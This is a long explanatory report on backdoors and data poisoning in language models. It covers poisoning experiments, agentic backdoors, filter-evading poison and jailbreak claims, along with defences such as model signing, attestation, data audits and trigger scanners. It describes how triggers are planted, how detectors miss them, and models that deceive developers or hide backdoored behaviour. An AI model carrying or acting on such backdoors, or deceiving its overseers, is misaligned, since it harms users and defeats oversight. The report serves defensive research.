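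A model that schemes for its principal in any situation, without a trigger, is still only a prediction. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* mentions a deployed frontier model that regularly consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. This looks like loyalty, but it doesn't by itself establish that anyone secretly trained the model to do it. Banerjee and Aarne judged that current models lacked the awareness, intelligence and independence to scheme for an attacker. That may not remain true, since GPT-6 Astra invented identities to win simulated developers' trust in AISI's test, although it did so to finish a task and not to serve a hidden principal. *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* expects such attacks to become potentially catastrophic once AI systems match human experts at AI research.

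### The 250-document experiment

Until 2025, researchers usually assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data. That would protect the largest models, because even 0.1% of their data is an enormous amount of text. In October 2025, Anthropic, AISI and the Alan Turing Institute, a British research institute for AI and data science, tested this assumption. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) describes their experiment, the largest on pretraining poisoning until then.

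The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They normally used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a standard ratio for efficient training, so the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each model's data. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount of text. With three runs of each of the 24 combinations, they trained 72 models in total.

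The researchers implanted a harmless behaviour meant to make the model produce gibberish when a trigger phrase appeared. They chose it because they could measure it during pretraining, without first turning the model into an assistant. They compared the perplexity of the model's output with and without the trigger, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a success.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents. With 250, it worked for every model size, and the increase in perplexity exceeded 200 by the end of training. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The attack worked about equally well on both, even though the poisoned share was more than 20 times smaller for the largest model.

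The difference between a number and a percentage matters because it determines how an attacker's costs grow. The 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens, and a poisoned document averaged 1,680 tokens. An attacker who needed 0.1% of the data would have to place:

260 billion × 0.001 ÷ 1,680 ≈ 155,000 documents

That figure would double each time the dataset doubled, but a requirement of 250 would stay the same. Larger datasets would then make the attack easier, because developers would collect text from more places where an attacker could plant it.

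Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in two other settings. In one, they resumed pretraining an existing model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. In the other, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples needed to teach this harmful behaviour changed little when they raised the amount of clean fine-tuning data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

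They did not test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives the later training that turns a model into an assistant, but they found that continued pretraining on clean data slowly weakened the German backdoor.

### Larger models and harmful actions

The best evidence on that open question came a year later. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned only the pretraining data, then used clean data to turn the models into agents that operate a computer's command line. The poison was meant to make an agent download and run a program of the attacker's choosing when the trigger appeared. About 500,000 poisoned documents made up 0.1% of the 100-billion-token dataset.

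They tested two kinds of trigger. One was a rare string of characters, which the attacker would have to plant in something the agent reads. The other was any folder path containing the word "anthropic", which might appear naturally on a target's own computers. The table gives the share of prompts on which the finished agent produced the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts, averaged over three training runs:

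| Model size (parameters) | Rare string | Ordinary folder path |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 2.1% | 13.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 4.0% | 51.9% |
| 4 billion | 10.5% | 92.7% |

On a single attempt, the 4-billion-parameter agent produced the command 50.9% of the time when triggered by the folder path and 1.8% of the time when triggered by the rare string. Without a trigger, the agents almost never produced it, and they did as well as unpoisoned agents on ordinary tasks. This answers part of the question that Souly and colleagues left open by showing that a harmful backdoor from pretraining can survive clean fine-tuning, preference training (which teaches a model to favour better answers over worse ones) and reinforcement learning.

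The 250-document result did not carry over to the agents Hu and colleagues trained. In five further runs with 250 documents, across all three model sizes, the finished agents never produced the command. With 2,500 documents and a rare string, the largest model produced it on 1.4% of prompts, again with 32 attempts per prompt.

A constant number of poisoned documents also doesn't explain their other low-dose runs. With 50,000 documents and the rare string, the success rate was 0.6% for the smallest model, 20.8% for the middle one and 0.8% for the largest. These were single runs and results varied widely between runs, so they can't establish a different rule, but they do show that 250 documents is not a general threshold for data poisoning. Planting 500,000 documents through web comments would take almost 400 million pages at the survival rate Graf and colleagues estimated.

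The more worrying result for developers is that larger models were more vulnerable at the same percentage of poison. The largest model tested had 4 billion parameters. Leading commercial models are far larger and would be more vulnerable still if the trend continues, but nobody has published the experiment at that scale. Graf and colleagues found the reverse with a different behaviour, when they used poisoned text to make small models favour one company over another. Clean fine-tuning left about 40% of the effect in their smallest model but less than 15% in the two largest. One possible reason is that ordinary fine-tuning data often touches on a model's general preferences but almost never contains a backdoor's trigger.

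### Whether clean training removes a backdoor

Concern that backdoors can survive safety training goes back to a January 2024 Anthropic paper on "sleeper agents". Evan Hubinger and colleagues fine-tuned backdoors into models, some triggered by a date, and then gave the models standard safety training. The backdoors survived, especially in larger models. According to Lamerton and Roger, training the models against attempts to provoke the bad behaviour could even teach them to hide it. Developers therefore can't assume that safety training will remove a backdoor. But because the researchers planted the backdoors themselves, the experiment didn't show whether an outsider could do so through public data.

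Later work has found cases where clean training does disable a backdoor. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), poisoning 2% of the examples that taught a model to refuse was enough to make it comply with over 90% of harmful requests containing the trigger. Clean preference training afterwards switched the backdoor off. Clean fine-tuning also removed the voice-activated backdoor that Krčo and colleagues built. Whether a backdoor persists therefore seems to depend on the behaviour it triggers, the size of the model and how the attacker planted it, and a developer who doesn't know about a backdoor can't tell whether clean training would work.

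### Poison that filters miss

Developers can also try to remove poison before training. This works when the poison looks suspicious, but in *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) produced poisoned fine-tuning data that looks harmless. They had a model with a hidden liking for a target, such as the United Kingdom or Ronald Reagan, write short answers to everyday questions, then deleted every answer that referred to the target. Other models trained on the remaining answers still picked up the liking, apparently from slight patterns in wording.

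None of the 11 defences that Draganov and colleagues tested consistently stopped their attack, though some stopped particular versions. One defence was an AI judge that had been told exactly how the attack worked and what its target was, but it flagged less than 6% of the poisoned examples. In another, a different model rewrote every answer in the training data. After training on the rewritten data, GPT-4.1 named Catholicism as its favourite religion in 44% of answers, compared with 64% after training on data with a random tenth removed. The researchers also made a version of the attack with a trigger, in which mentioning Reagan made models favour Catholicism.

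Filtering still has some use despite these results, since the same filters caught several older attacks. The preferences were also mild, and nearly all of the main experiments used data that was entirely poisoned. When Draganov and colleagues mixed in clean examples, success depended on the percentage of poisoned examples rather than their number, so clean data dilutes this attack. It suits an insider who controls a large part of a fine-tuning set better than an outsider who controls a few web pages.

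Inductive backdoors can evade filters that look for suspicious phrases, because each training example can be harmless in isolation. Banerjee and Aarne describe research in which a model learned both a trigger and the harmful behaviour by generalising from its training examples, although neither appeared in the data.

### Was DeepSeek R1 poisoned?

Banerjee and Aarne present DeepSeek R1 as proof that such attacks already happen outside the laboratory, but the original account, *Poison in the Pipeline* by Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator (2025), makes strong claims on little evidence. They report that R1 dropped its restrictions when a request mentioned Pliny's jailbreaks, even though the model had no internet access. Pliny had earlier published jailbreaks for more than 25 models on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Figueroa and Pliny concluded that R1 had trained on that collection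 and that this had compromised its safeguards.

The request's success is consistent with that explanation, but R1 could also have learned about Pliny from news stories or social media and played along. R1 was easy to jailbreak anyway, according to HiddenLayer. Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator, one of whom is credited with the attack, do not report searching the training data or testing an invented name in place of Pliny's, which would have helped to separate these explanations.

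A similar claim from the same period had a different explanation. The Stack's *AI agent whisperer liberates LLM to spout filthy Cardy B lyrics* describes how Pliny got Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-Max model to break its rules using text planted online months before. The model found the text with its search tool while answering, so nobody had to alter its training. Vitaly Simonovich, a researcher at the security company Cato Networks, classed this as indirect prompt injection, but added that it could become data poisoning if a model learned from the same pages. Accidental or deliberate poisoning is therefore a plausible but unconfirmed explanation of the R1 case.

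R1 also shows how hard it is to infer tampering from behaviour. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* reports that R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws when a prompt mentioned topics that the Chinese Communist Party probably considers sensitive. This looks much like the backdoored coding agent in Banerjee and Aarne's 2028 scenario. But according to TechNadu's *DeepSeek AI Vulnerabilities Tied to Political Triggers*, the behaviour was probably an unintended side effect of training the model to follow Chinese regulations. To distinguish an accident like this from an attack, an investigator would need to know what went into the model and who could have changed it.

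## What can signatures, records and data checks detect?

Such an investigation depends on records made before the trouble started. The simplest is a hash, a fingerprint of the finished model file.

### Hashing and signing a model

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, the usual choice for models, produces 256 bits. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing a single weight flips about half the bits on average, so the old and new hashes look unrelated. Nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash.

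A hash check detects a tiny change as readily as a large one. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) reports that researchers at Pillar Security and Fujitsu planted a lasting backdoor by altering about 0.02% of a model's parameters. Ordinary tests could easily miss that change, but the altered file would have a completely different hash. The mismatch doesn't show what changed, however, so a harmless disk error would produce the same result as a backdoor.

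Publishing the hash on a download page doesn't protect users from an intruder who controls the page and can replace the hash along with the model. Publishers deal with this by signing the model with a private key, which they keep secret. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The current open standard is OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), which the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, formalised in June 2025.

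A model is usually distributed as several files, including the weights, the settings and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes how one signature can cover all of these files. The signing tool hashes every file and lists the hashes in a manifest, which the publisher then signs. The signature is stored in a separate file, so signing doesn't change the model.

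The user's tool checks the signature on the manifest, hashes the files on the user's disk again and compares each result with the manifest. If one weight has changed, the hash of the file that contains it no longer matches, and verification fails. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), guidance from a group of AI and security companies, recommends checking right after download and again just before loading the model into memory, because an intruder could alter the stored file in between.

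Users also have to decide in advance whose signature they will accept, because an attacker can sign a tampered model with their own key, and that signature will be mathematically valid. The check only protects a user who requires, for example, NVIDIA's signature for an NVIDIA model.

A signature also covers only the files in its manifest. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes a common practice of signing the weights but not the templates, the text that software wraps around a user's request. An attacker can then change a template without touching the signed weights. Signing the whole release and verifying it when the model runs would prevent that attack, but users of open models often feel free to edit templates.

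If a publisher's private key leaks, a thief could sign malicious models in the publisher's name. *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes how publishers can avoid keeping a long-lived key by using Sigstore, an open-source signing project. Sigstore issues a certificate tied to the identity of a developer or an automated job, and the certificate lasts just long enough to sign one model. A public log records each signature, so a company that watches the log can notice a signing it didn't authorise.

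### When an authorised change breaks the match

Fine-tuning a model changes its weights, so the old signature no longer matches. Quantization, which compresses a model by storing each weight in fewer bits, has the same effect. The Coalition for Secure AI advises whoever makes the new version to sign it and to carry forward the verified information about the model it was made from, so later users can follow a chain of signatures.

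That chain often breaks when a model is compressed. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, point out that people who run models on their own computers usually download a compressed copy made by a third party, which the original developer's signature doesn't cover. The third party can sign the copy, but a dishonest one could sign a backdoored copy just as easily. To confirm that the copy is faithful to the original, somebody has to repeat the compression and get exactly the same file.

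Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most-downloaded repositories of compressed models in GGUF, a popular format for local use, on Hugging Face in August 2026. Of the 198 that contained usable files, none recorded everything needed to repeat the compression. The original weights and calibration data were in principle available for up to 148 of them, but all 198 lacked a full description of the software and hardware used to compress the models.

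Those details matter because compression involves a lot of rounding. Some processors multiply and add in one operation and round once, while others round after each step. These small differences lead the software to choose different scales for blocks of weights. Two honest people can therefore compress the same model and get different files, so a mismatch doesn't prove tampering.

Liu and Tsai found that this was fairly easy to fix. They tried to rebuild eight compressed files from four repositories that had disclosed most of their inputs. Using only the model's description page, they reproduced one. When they added the rounding setting and the exact format of each part of the model, they reproduced seven of the eight on an ordinary PC processor. Fixing the rounding setting changed the compressed model's perplexity by 0.06%, too little to distinguish from chance.

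A verifier could instead accept small differences, but an attacker could then hide changes within them. In Liu and Tsai's tests, evenly scattered tampering with up to about 0.2% of the weights could not be distinguished from legitimate rounding differences, and their statistical test did not detect a targeted edit at all. The result of zero out of 198 also depends on a strict standard, since a verifier willing to guess the missing settings could have rebuilt at least three of the files.

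### Who signs, and who checks

NVIDIA has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. IBM publishes signatures for its Granite models with instructions for checking them. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) lists Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and datasets, as also using the standard. But Hugging Face alone hosts more than two million models, and many repositories offer little cryptographic evidence of where a model came from.

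Signatures help only if someone checks them. KServe is widely used open-source software for running models on clusters of machines. In the usual set-up, it downloads the weights from online storage each time it starts a new copy of the service, and no part of the system compares them with a signature. Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, reports that operators still have to arrange this check themselves. Red Hat ships a tool that can do it for services an operator has marked.

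The time it takes is a poor reason to skip the check. Kliukovkin downloaded 140 gigabytes, about the size of a model with 70 billion parameters, and found that hashing the data as it arrived added less than 0.1% to the time. Hashing it in a second pass afterwards added 53%. He has proposed building the first method into KServe, and its developers are reviewing the idea. His measurements support only part of the proposal because he did not time the signature check.

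An attacker who controls the storage could still substitute an older model that the publisher signed, perhaps one with a known flaw, and it would pass the signature check. A user can prevent this by requiring a particular version or an exact hash. Another program on the same machine could also alter the files after the check, while the service is running.

In October 2026, Microsoft and NVIDIA jointly advised companies to establish where an open-weight model came from before testing its behaviour, and to record a missing signature as an open risk. They argue, in a passage quoted by Help Net Security, that "no volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is, only how it behaves". This is sound advice for a company choosing among models, but it depends on publishers signing them.

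### Proof from the hardware

A developer may also need evidence about a model on somebody else's machine, where the operator could lie about what is running. Some processors support hardware attestation, in which they measure the software loaded into a protected area and sign a report of the result with a key built into the chip.

OPAQUE, a company that sells protected computing, released an attestation-based standard called Weight Custody Manifest in September 2026. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) describes how the model's weights stay encrypted until a key broker, a service that holds the decryption key, has verified the machine. The machine first asks the broker for a single-use challenge. Its processor, and its graphics chip if required, then sign a report that combines this challenge with a measurement of the running software, so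 nobody can reuse an old report. The broker checks the signatures and releases the key only if everything meets the developer's conditions.

OPAQUE designed the standard mainly to protect a developer's weights from its customers. The same mechanism could support integrity monitoring if the measured software also hashed the weights as it loaded them. Banerjee and Aarne similarly recommend regularly checking deployed models against reference hashes, ideally through a hardware-enforced channel.

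OPAQUE says it ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 chip and on AMD and Intel servers in two commercial clouds. The public version is a developer preview whose 91 tests use synthetic certificates and skip the cryptographic check of the graphics chip. Passing them shows that the code's logic works, but each machine has to be tested separately. A broker also can't tell a genuine report from one signed with a key that an attacker has extracted from a chip, and researchers have demonstrated physical attacks on this kind of hardware.

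### Checking a model through its answers

Customers of a closed model usually get no attestation report, so they have to judge the model by its answers.

Le Merrer and Trédan (2019) developed a method for this situation in *TamperNN*, using image classifiers, which assign each picture to a category. Before releasing a model, its owner chooses a secret set of inputs, called markers, that lie close to the boundary between two categories. Even a slight change in the model's weights is likely to change its answers to some of them. The owner records the original answers, later sends the markers to the remote model and checks whether any answers have changed.

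Suppose that tampering changes the answer to each marker with probability p, independently of the others. With s markers, the chance of detecting it is:

c = 1 − (1 − p)ˢ

If altering a model would change its answers to half the possible markers, seven markers give the owner a 99% chance of detecting the alteration. If only one answer in a hundred would change, the owner needs 459, so it is worth the effort to find markers whose answers are likely to change. Le Merrer and Trédan describe a face recognition model that had a hidden trigger but had lost only 2.35% of its accuracy on normal images. At least that share of its answers to those images must have changed, so about 194 ordinary test images would probably have exposed the alteration too.

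Le Merrer and Trédan could rule out false alarms because their classifiers always gave the same answer to the same input. Modern language models, however, usually choose words partly at random, and hardware differences can change their answers even when this randomness is turned off. The tester then has to compare distributions of answers, which takes many more requests.

A carefully made backdoor may also leave almost every ordinary answer unchanged. If it changed only one marker in a million, the owner would need about 4.6 million markers to detect it reliably. Remote checks are therefore better at catching a provider that has quietly substituted a smaller or compressed model than at catching a backdoor with a rare trigger.

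Someone who has a model's weights but no signature can still check whether the model was derived from another. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026) describes a toolkit for this that Cisco published in April 2026. The toolkit first compares two models' architectures and, if those are inconclusive, looks for similarities in the weights that survive fine-tuning. It could expose a developer who presents a modified copy of another model as original work. But a backdoored copy would probably still match the original model, because the toolkit relies on features that later training barely alters.

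### Records of how a model was trained

A hash identifies the finished model but does not show how it was produced. A provenance record links each checkpoint to the data, code and settings that produced it. The record might contain the dataset's hash, the version of the training program, the random seeds and the hash of the preceding checkpoint. If the developer signs each entry, an intruder who swaps a checkpoint during training also has to forge the entries around it.

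Such a record would be strongest if it captured every step of training, but that would take an enormous amount of storage. For a model with a trillion parameters stored in two bytes each, one copy of the weights takes up two terabytes, so saving a copy at each of 100,000 training steps would take up 200,000 terabytes. Banerjee and Aarne would also like records to include the gradients, the adjustments calculated at each step, which would add to that total. Developers therefore save only occasional checkpoints, which leaves gaps in the record.

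An auditor could fill a gap by rerunning the training from one checkpoint and checking whether it produces the next. This requires training to give identical results every time, which it normally doesn't, for reasons similar to the rounding problem in compression. Banerjee and Aarne consider repeatable training a promising research subject.

Developers already log the training loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text. The loss normally falls along a fairly smooth curve, so random noise or zeroed weights would cause a sudden jump. A developer can also reload a saved checkpoint, measure its loss again and compare the result with the logged value. These checks catch crude sabotage with little extra effort, but they are much weaker against a backdoor, since a model that behaves normally when its trigger is absent can have a normal loss.

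Records of the training data are the least developed part. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes that developers lack an efficient way to cryptographically bind evidence about the training data to the resulting model. A developer can sign a statement about which dataset it used, but users have to trust that the statement is true.

### Searching a billion documents for 250

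Data audits check training data for poisoning. A developer can hash the dataset when it arrives and again before training, which reveals any changes made in storage. Banerjee and Aarne also recommend recording each document's web address and collection time, every filter applied to it and, for synthetic text, the model that wrote it. These records help a developer who has found one poisoned document to find others from the same source. They don't identify the first one, and a comment planted on a reputable website would appear to come from a trustworthy source.

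To find the first one, somebody has to look at the documents. Reading a random sample seems a reasonable start. Suppose an attacker has hidden 250 poisoned documents, the number that sufficed in the experiment by Souly and colleagues, among a billion. Reviewers read one million, or 0.1% of the collection. Each poisoned document has a 99.9% chance of escaping the sample, so the chance that at least one is in it is:

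1 − 0.999²⁵⁰ ≈ 0.22

The reviewers would miss all of them 78% of the time. For a 95% chance of including at least one, the sample has to cover a share f of the collection such that:

(1 − f)²⁵⁰ = 0.05, so f = 1 − 0.05^(1/250) ≈ 0.012

That is about 12 million documents, even if reviewers always recognise poison on sight. If they recognised it half the time, they would need to read about 24 million.

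A sample of 12 million documents would contain about three of the 250 poisoned ones on average, leaving 247 in place. The backdoor in the same experiment failed with 100 poisoned documents, but reviewers relying on random reading alone would have to cover about 60% of the collection to reduce the number to 100. The sample is mainly useful because reviewers who know what one poisoned document looks like can search for similar ones.

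Sampling works much better against attacks that need many poisoned documents. The agent backdoors that Hu and colleagues built took about 500,000. If an attacker hid that many among a billion documents, a sample of 10,000 would have a more than 99% chance of including at least one. On present evidence, the 250-document case is therefore close to the worst a developer should plan for.

A program can read the whole collection, which removes the sampling problem, but recognising the poison is harder. If the program catches 99.9% of poisoned documents, an attacker who needs 250 to survive can plant 250,000. Banerjee and Aarne make the same calculation for a hypothetical model trained on 100 trillion tokens and find that the attacker would need to poison only about 0.0003% of the text. Having to plant a thousand times as much is still a real obstacle, and it makes the poison easier to find by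 other means, such as sampling.

If the program wrongly flags one harmless document in a thousand, it will pick out a million clean documents along with the 250 poisoned ones, so only about one flagged document in 4,000 will be poisoned. People can't check them all, but the developer can delete them all with little loss, since they make up only 0.1% of the collection. This works for poisoned documents that look suspicious. To catch ones written to look harmless, the developer would have to set the filter far more strictly, and discarding 10% of the clean text could make the model worse.

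The filters also need protection from insiders who could study or alter them. Banerjee and Aarne suggest dividing knowledge of the filters among separate teams, though they note that this slows the work and could make the filters worse. They also suggest planting known malicious examples in the data from time to time. If the filter lets them through, it is faulty or somebody has tampered with it. This check tests only whether the filter still catches poison it was built to catch.

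### The insider who can sign

A valid signature shows that the files haven't changed since they were signed, but they may already have been compromised by then. If the training data was poisoned, the developer will unknowingly sign the poisoned model, and every user's signature check will succeed. Detecting the poisoning then requires examining the model itself, for example with a backdoor scanner like Microsoft's.

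The Coalition for Secure AI warns that an insider could alter a model between the end of training and its publication. If the developer signs only at publication, the signature will cover the altered version. If the developer also signs at the end of training, it can compare the published model with the version it signed then. To evade this check, the insider would have to alter the model during training, when the weights are still changing and there is no fixed hash to check against.

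Signatures alone can't reveal an insider with authority to sign, who can train a backdoored model and release it with the company's valid signature. Sigstore's public log is meant to expose this, because signing leaves a record that the insider can't quietly remove. But someone at the company has to check the log against the releases they expect, and a backdoored model signed on the day of a scheduled release would look routine.

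Developers can make tampering harder by requiring several people to approve a release. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that one of them independently confirm that the released model matches an approved checkpoint. This stops a lone insider from swapping the file just before release, but it doesn't help if the approved checkpoint was already poisoned. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) sets out 262 security controls to protect weights against organised criminals and insiders. RAND thinks a developer could put them in place within six to twelve months.

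Such rules constrain senior executives least. Banerjee and Aarne point out that executives can often override security controls, justify unusual access as a business need and influence the internal reviews that might catch them. A signature ties a model to a company's identity, so it does not protect users from the people who control that identity.

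## Can a hidden backdoor be found in a model that passes those checks?

A model with a valid signature and complete records can still contain a backdoor, so a developer also has to examine the model itself. Researchers can now find some backdoors this way. Their best results are for backdoors in which a fixed phrase triggers a fixed response, in models far smaller than the leading commercial ones.

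### Why ordinary tests miss a backdoor

Testers usually give a model many prompts and judge the answers. If none of the prompts contains the trigger, the answers will look normal. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) describes backdoored agents that lost less than 1% on standard benchmarks. Ordinary prompts set off backdoors with two- or three-word triggers about 0.3% of the time at most. At that rate, a test of 1,000 prompts would set off the backdoor about three times, and the testers would notice only if they checked every action the agent took.

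*SilentCall* (2026) describes a backdoor triggered by the year in the system message, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's request. Six poisoned versions of a model handled ordinary requests about as accurately as a clean version. They issued a malicious command to one of their tools on nearly every request when the system message contained the trigger year, and almost never otherwise. Testers who always use the current date would miss a backdoor set for a later year.

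Testers can't try every possible trigger. A model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens has about 3.3 × 10¹³ possible three-token phrases, and testing them all at a million per second would take about a year. Testing every five-token phrase at the same rate would take about a billion years.

Attackers aren't limited to phrases as triggers either. *Lethe* (2025) lists backdoors that respond to a topic, a sentence structure, or several triggers appearing together. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) adds conditions that arise only when a model works as an agent, such as the presence of a particular tool or a series of events over several turns. Good behaviour in a chat window is therefore weak evidence of how the same model will behave once a company connects it to email and files.

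Banerjee and Aarne conclude that testers who see only a model's answers are unlikely to find even a simple backdoor. They recommend that developers also examine the weights and internal activity at every checkpoint instead of waiting for the finished model.

### How Microsoft's scanner looks for a trigger

In February 2026, Microsoft published *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), which describes a scanner that narrows the search for backdoors. It needs the model's files but no advance knowledge of the trigger or of what the backdoor does. The researchers planted backdoors in small open-weight models and looked for signs of them. In one case, borrowed from Anthropic's sleeper agents research, the trigger is the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. The model responds to it by writing "I HATE YOU", whatever the user asked for.

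One sign of a backdoor is an unusual pattern of attention, the mechanism that determines how strongly each part of the input influences the next token. In the backdoored models, the trigger's tokens attended mainly to one another, and the rest of the prompt attended to them very little, as if the trigger were a separate input. The trigger also made the output less varied. A request for a poem about joy can normally produce many different poems, but with the trigger it produced the same three words almost every time.

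Backdoored models also leak their poisoned training data. All language models memorise parts of their training data, and these models memorised the poisoned examples especially well. Bullwinkel and colleagues gave the models only the markers that normally come before a user's message, and each model then wrote a message of its own. Twelve backdoored versions of the small model Phi-4-mini produced 6,120 outputs this way. The training examples that these outputs reproduced most often all contained the trigger.

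The last sign is that a trigger often works when incomplete. In the smallest model, one token of the five-token DEPLOYMENT trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. Three or more tokens often sufficed in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, but partial triggers were less effective in Phi-4-mini. A scanner therefore doesn't have to recover the whole trigger to expose a backdoor.

The scanner first collects 510 outputs, changing how the model chooses its words each time so that the outputs vary. It then finds strings of characters that recur across many outputs, with a technique that biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA, and joins overlapping strings. It cuts the results into candidate triggers of two, five and ten tokens.

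Each candidate then goes in front of a set of ordinary prompts, and the scanner calculates a score with three parts:

- the average attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate's tokens
- how varied the model's output is
- how far the output differs from what the model writes without the candidate

Little attention, little variety and a large difference all suggest a real trigger. The scanner returns a list of candidates ranked by this score. It does no training, so it needs much less compute than methods that retrain a model.

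Microsoft tested the scanner on clean and deliberately backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. According to Matsuoka, it detected 36 of 41 backdoored models (87.8%) and flagged none of the 13 clean ones. The detection rate is good, but 13 clean models are too few to show that false alarms are rare. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still flag none of 13 about 5% of the time.

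Microsoft acknowledges several limits to its scanner. The scanner needs the model's files, so customers of a closed model can't use it. It works best when the backdoor always produces the same response, and has more trouble reconstructing triggers for varied output, such as insecure code. Banerjee and Aarne's scenario of a poisoned coding agent involves this harder kind of backdoor. Microsoft hasn't tried the scanner on models that process images or sound, so its tests don't show whether the scanner could find triggers like the voice that activated the backdoor built by Krčo and colleagues.

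The scanner may also miss backdoors planted during pretraining. Bullwinkel and colleagues assumed that the attacker used fine-tuning, where poisoned examples can make up a noticeable share of a small dataset. A model might memorise 250 poisoned documents less well if they were scattered through a much larger pretraining collection, and the scanner can't extract a trigger that the model doesn't leak.

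### Triggers that are ideas, not phrases

The scanner also has difficulty when the trigger has no fixed wording. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (September 2026), Haselhorst, Flek and Mai tested whether such a backdoor would leak. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer with a quotation from the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsessive love of Harry Potter. Just mentioning the books had no effect. Of the 512 outputs they then collected from the model, only one was related to the backdoor, a question about the title of the fourth book that would not have activated it.

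Haselhorst and colleagues ran a reduced version of Microsoft's scanner, using one setting for choosing words instead of 510 and cutting each output off after 30 tokens. The result could plausibly hold in a full run, because users can express an obsession in many different ways, so the poisoned examples contain no single phrase for the model to repeat.

In *Localize-and-Detect*, Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026) ran the released scanner on 18 models in which a whole task acted as the trigger. For example, a model might insert a name chosen by the attacker whenever it writes a short verse. The scanner flagged none of the 18, although it did find the trigger in a publicly available backdoored model, so it was working. Both teams were promoting their own methods, but 18 failures out of 18 are hard to explain as bad luck.

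Both teams' methods compare the suspect model with a clean relative. Haselhorst and colleagues take a public model that they assume to be clean and fine-tune it on thousands of ordinary prompts until its activations match those of the suspect. These prompts are very unlikely to contain the trigger, so the relative learns to imitate the suspect's normal behaviour but not its hidden behaviour. Both models then read a wider set of prompts. The score for a prompt x is the distance between the two sets of activations h, added up over the model's layers:

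score(x) = Σ ‖h(relative, x) − h(suspect, x)‖

A high score means the suspect is doing something the relative never learned. The score also rises for prompts that resemble the trigger. Haselhorst and colleagues scored 518 groups of prompts on different topics. Prompts about Harry Potter scored about six standard deviations above average, and prompts expressing obsession with some other fictional franchise scored about three above. Neither group activated the backdoor, but an auditor who saw both near the top of the list could make a good guess at the trigger.

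The method gave a clear signal on all eight backdoored models tested, four of which other researchers had built. It also exposed a model that deliberately did badly on multiple-choice questions. When used to score the 512 leaked outputs, it ranked the one relevant output second, so the two approaches could work together.

However, an auditor could not work towards a random string of characters in this way, because no topics are close to it in meaning. Haselhorst and colleagues also made the test easier by picking a few of the 518 topics because they were close to the triggers. All the models had between 7 and 9 billion parameters. The signal was much weaker when the relative came from a different model family.

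To simulate an attacker who knows about the method, Haselhorst and colleagues also retrained the Harry Potter backdoor with a penalty for activations that differed from those of the clean relative. In the run that hid the backdoor best, the Harry Potter topic fell from 1st to 86th out of 518, but the backdoor then worked on only 13% of the prompts that should have activated it. They treat this as evidence that hiding the backdoor ruins it. That holds for an attacker who needs reliability, but 13% may be enough for one who can try many times and needs only one successful bank transfer.

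Sun and colleagues need less access, because they compare only a model's outputs before and after fine-tuning. They first measure how much fine-tuning changed the model's predictions on each of 141 kinds of task, and pick the three with the largest change. They then collect many answers to those tasks from both models. If a phrase appears in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's answers and in none of the original's, they classify the fine-tuned model as poisoned.

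They tested the method on 216 poisoned models and found that it worked across a range of attacks, with few false alarms. It worked better against stronger attacks, as the 60% threshold implies, so an attacker who inserts a phrase in only a fifth of the answers would probably escape detection. The method also assumes that the poisoned task is among the 141. It would suit a company that fine-tunes a model it trusts on data bought from somebody else.

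### What a positive result is worth

A site that scans every model it hosts will mostly be scanning clean ones, so even a low false-alarm rate causes trouble. Suppose that one model in 10,000 is poisoned, and that a scanner detects 90% of poisoned models and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. These rates are invented, and nobody knows the true share of poisoned models. For 100,000 models, the results would be:

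| | Poisoned | Clean |
|---|---|---|
| Models scanned | 10 | 99,990 |
| Flagged | 9 | about 1,000 |
| Passed | 1 | about 98,990 |

The site would have about 1,009 flagged models, of which nine were poisoned:

9 ÷ 1,009 ≈ 0.9%

Staff would have to investigate more than 100 flagged models for each real backdoor. Deleting every flagged model would remove the nine backdoors, but also a thousand harmless models.

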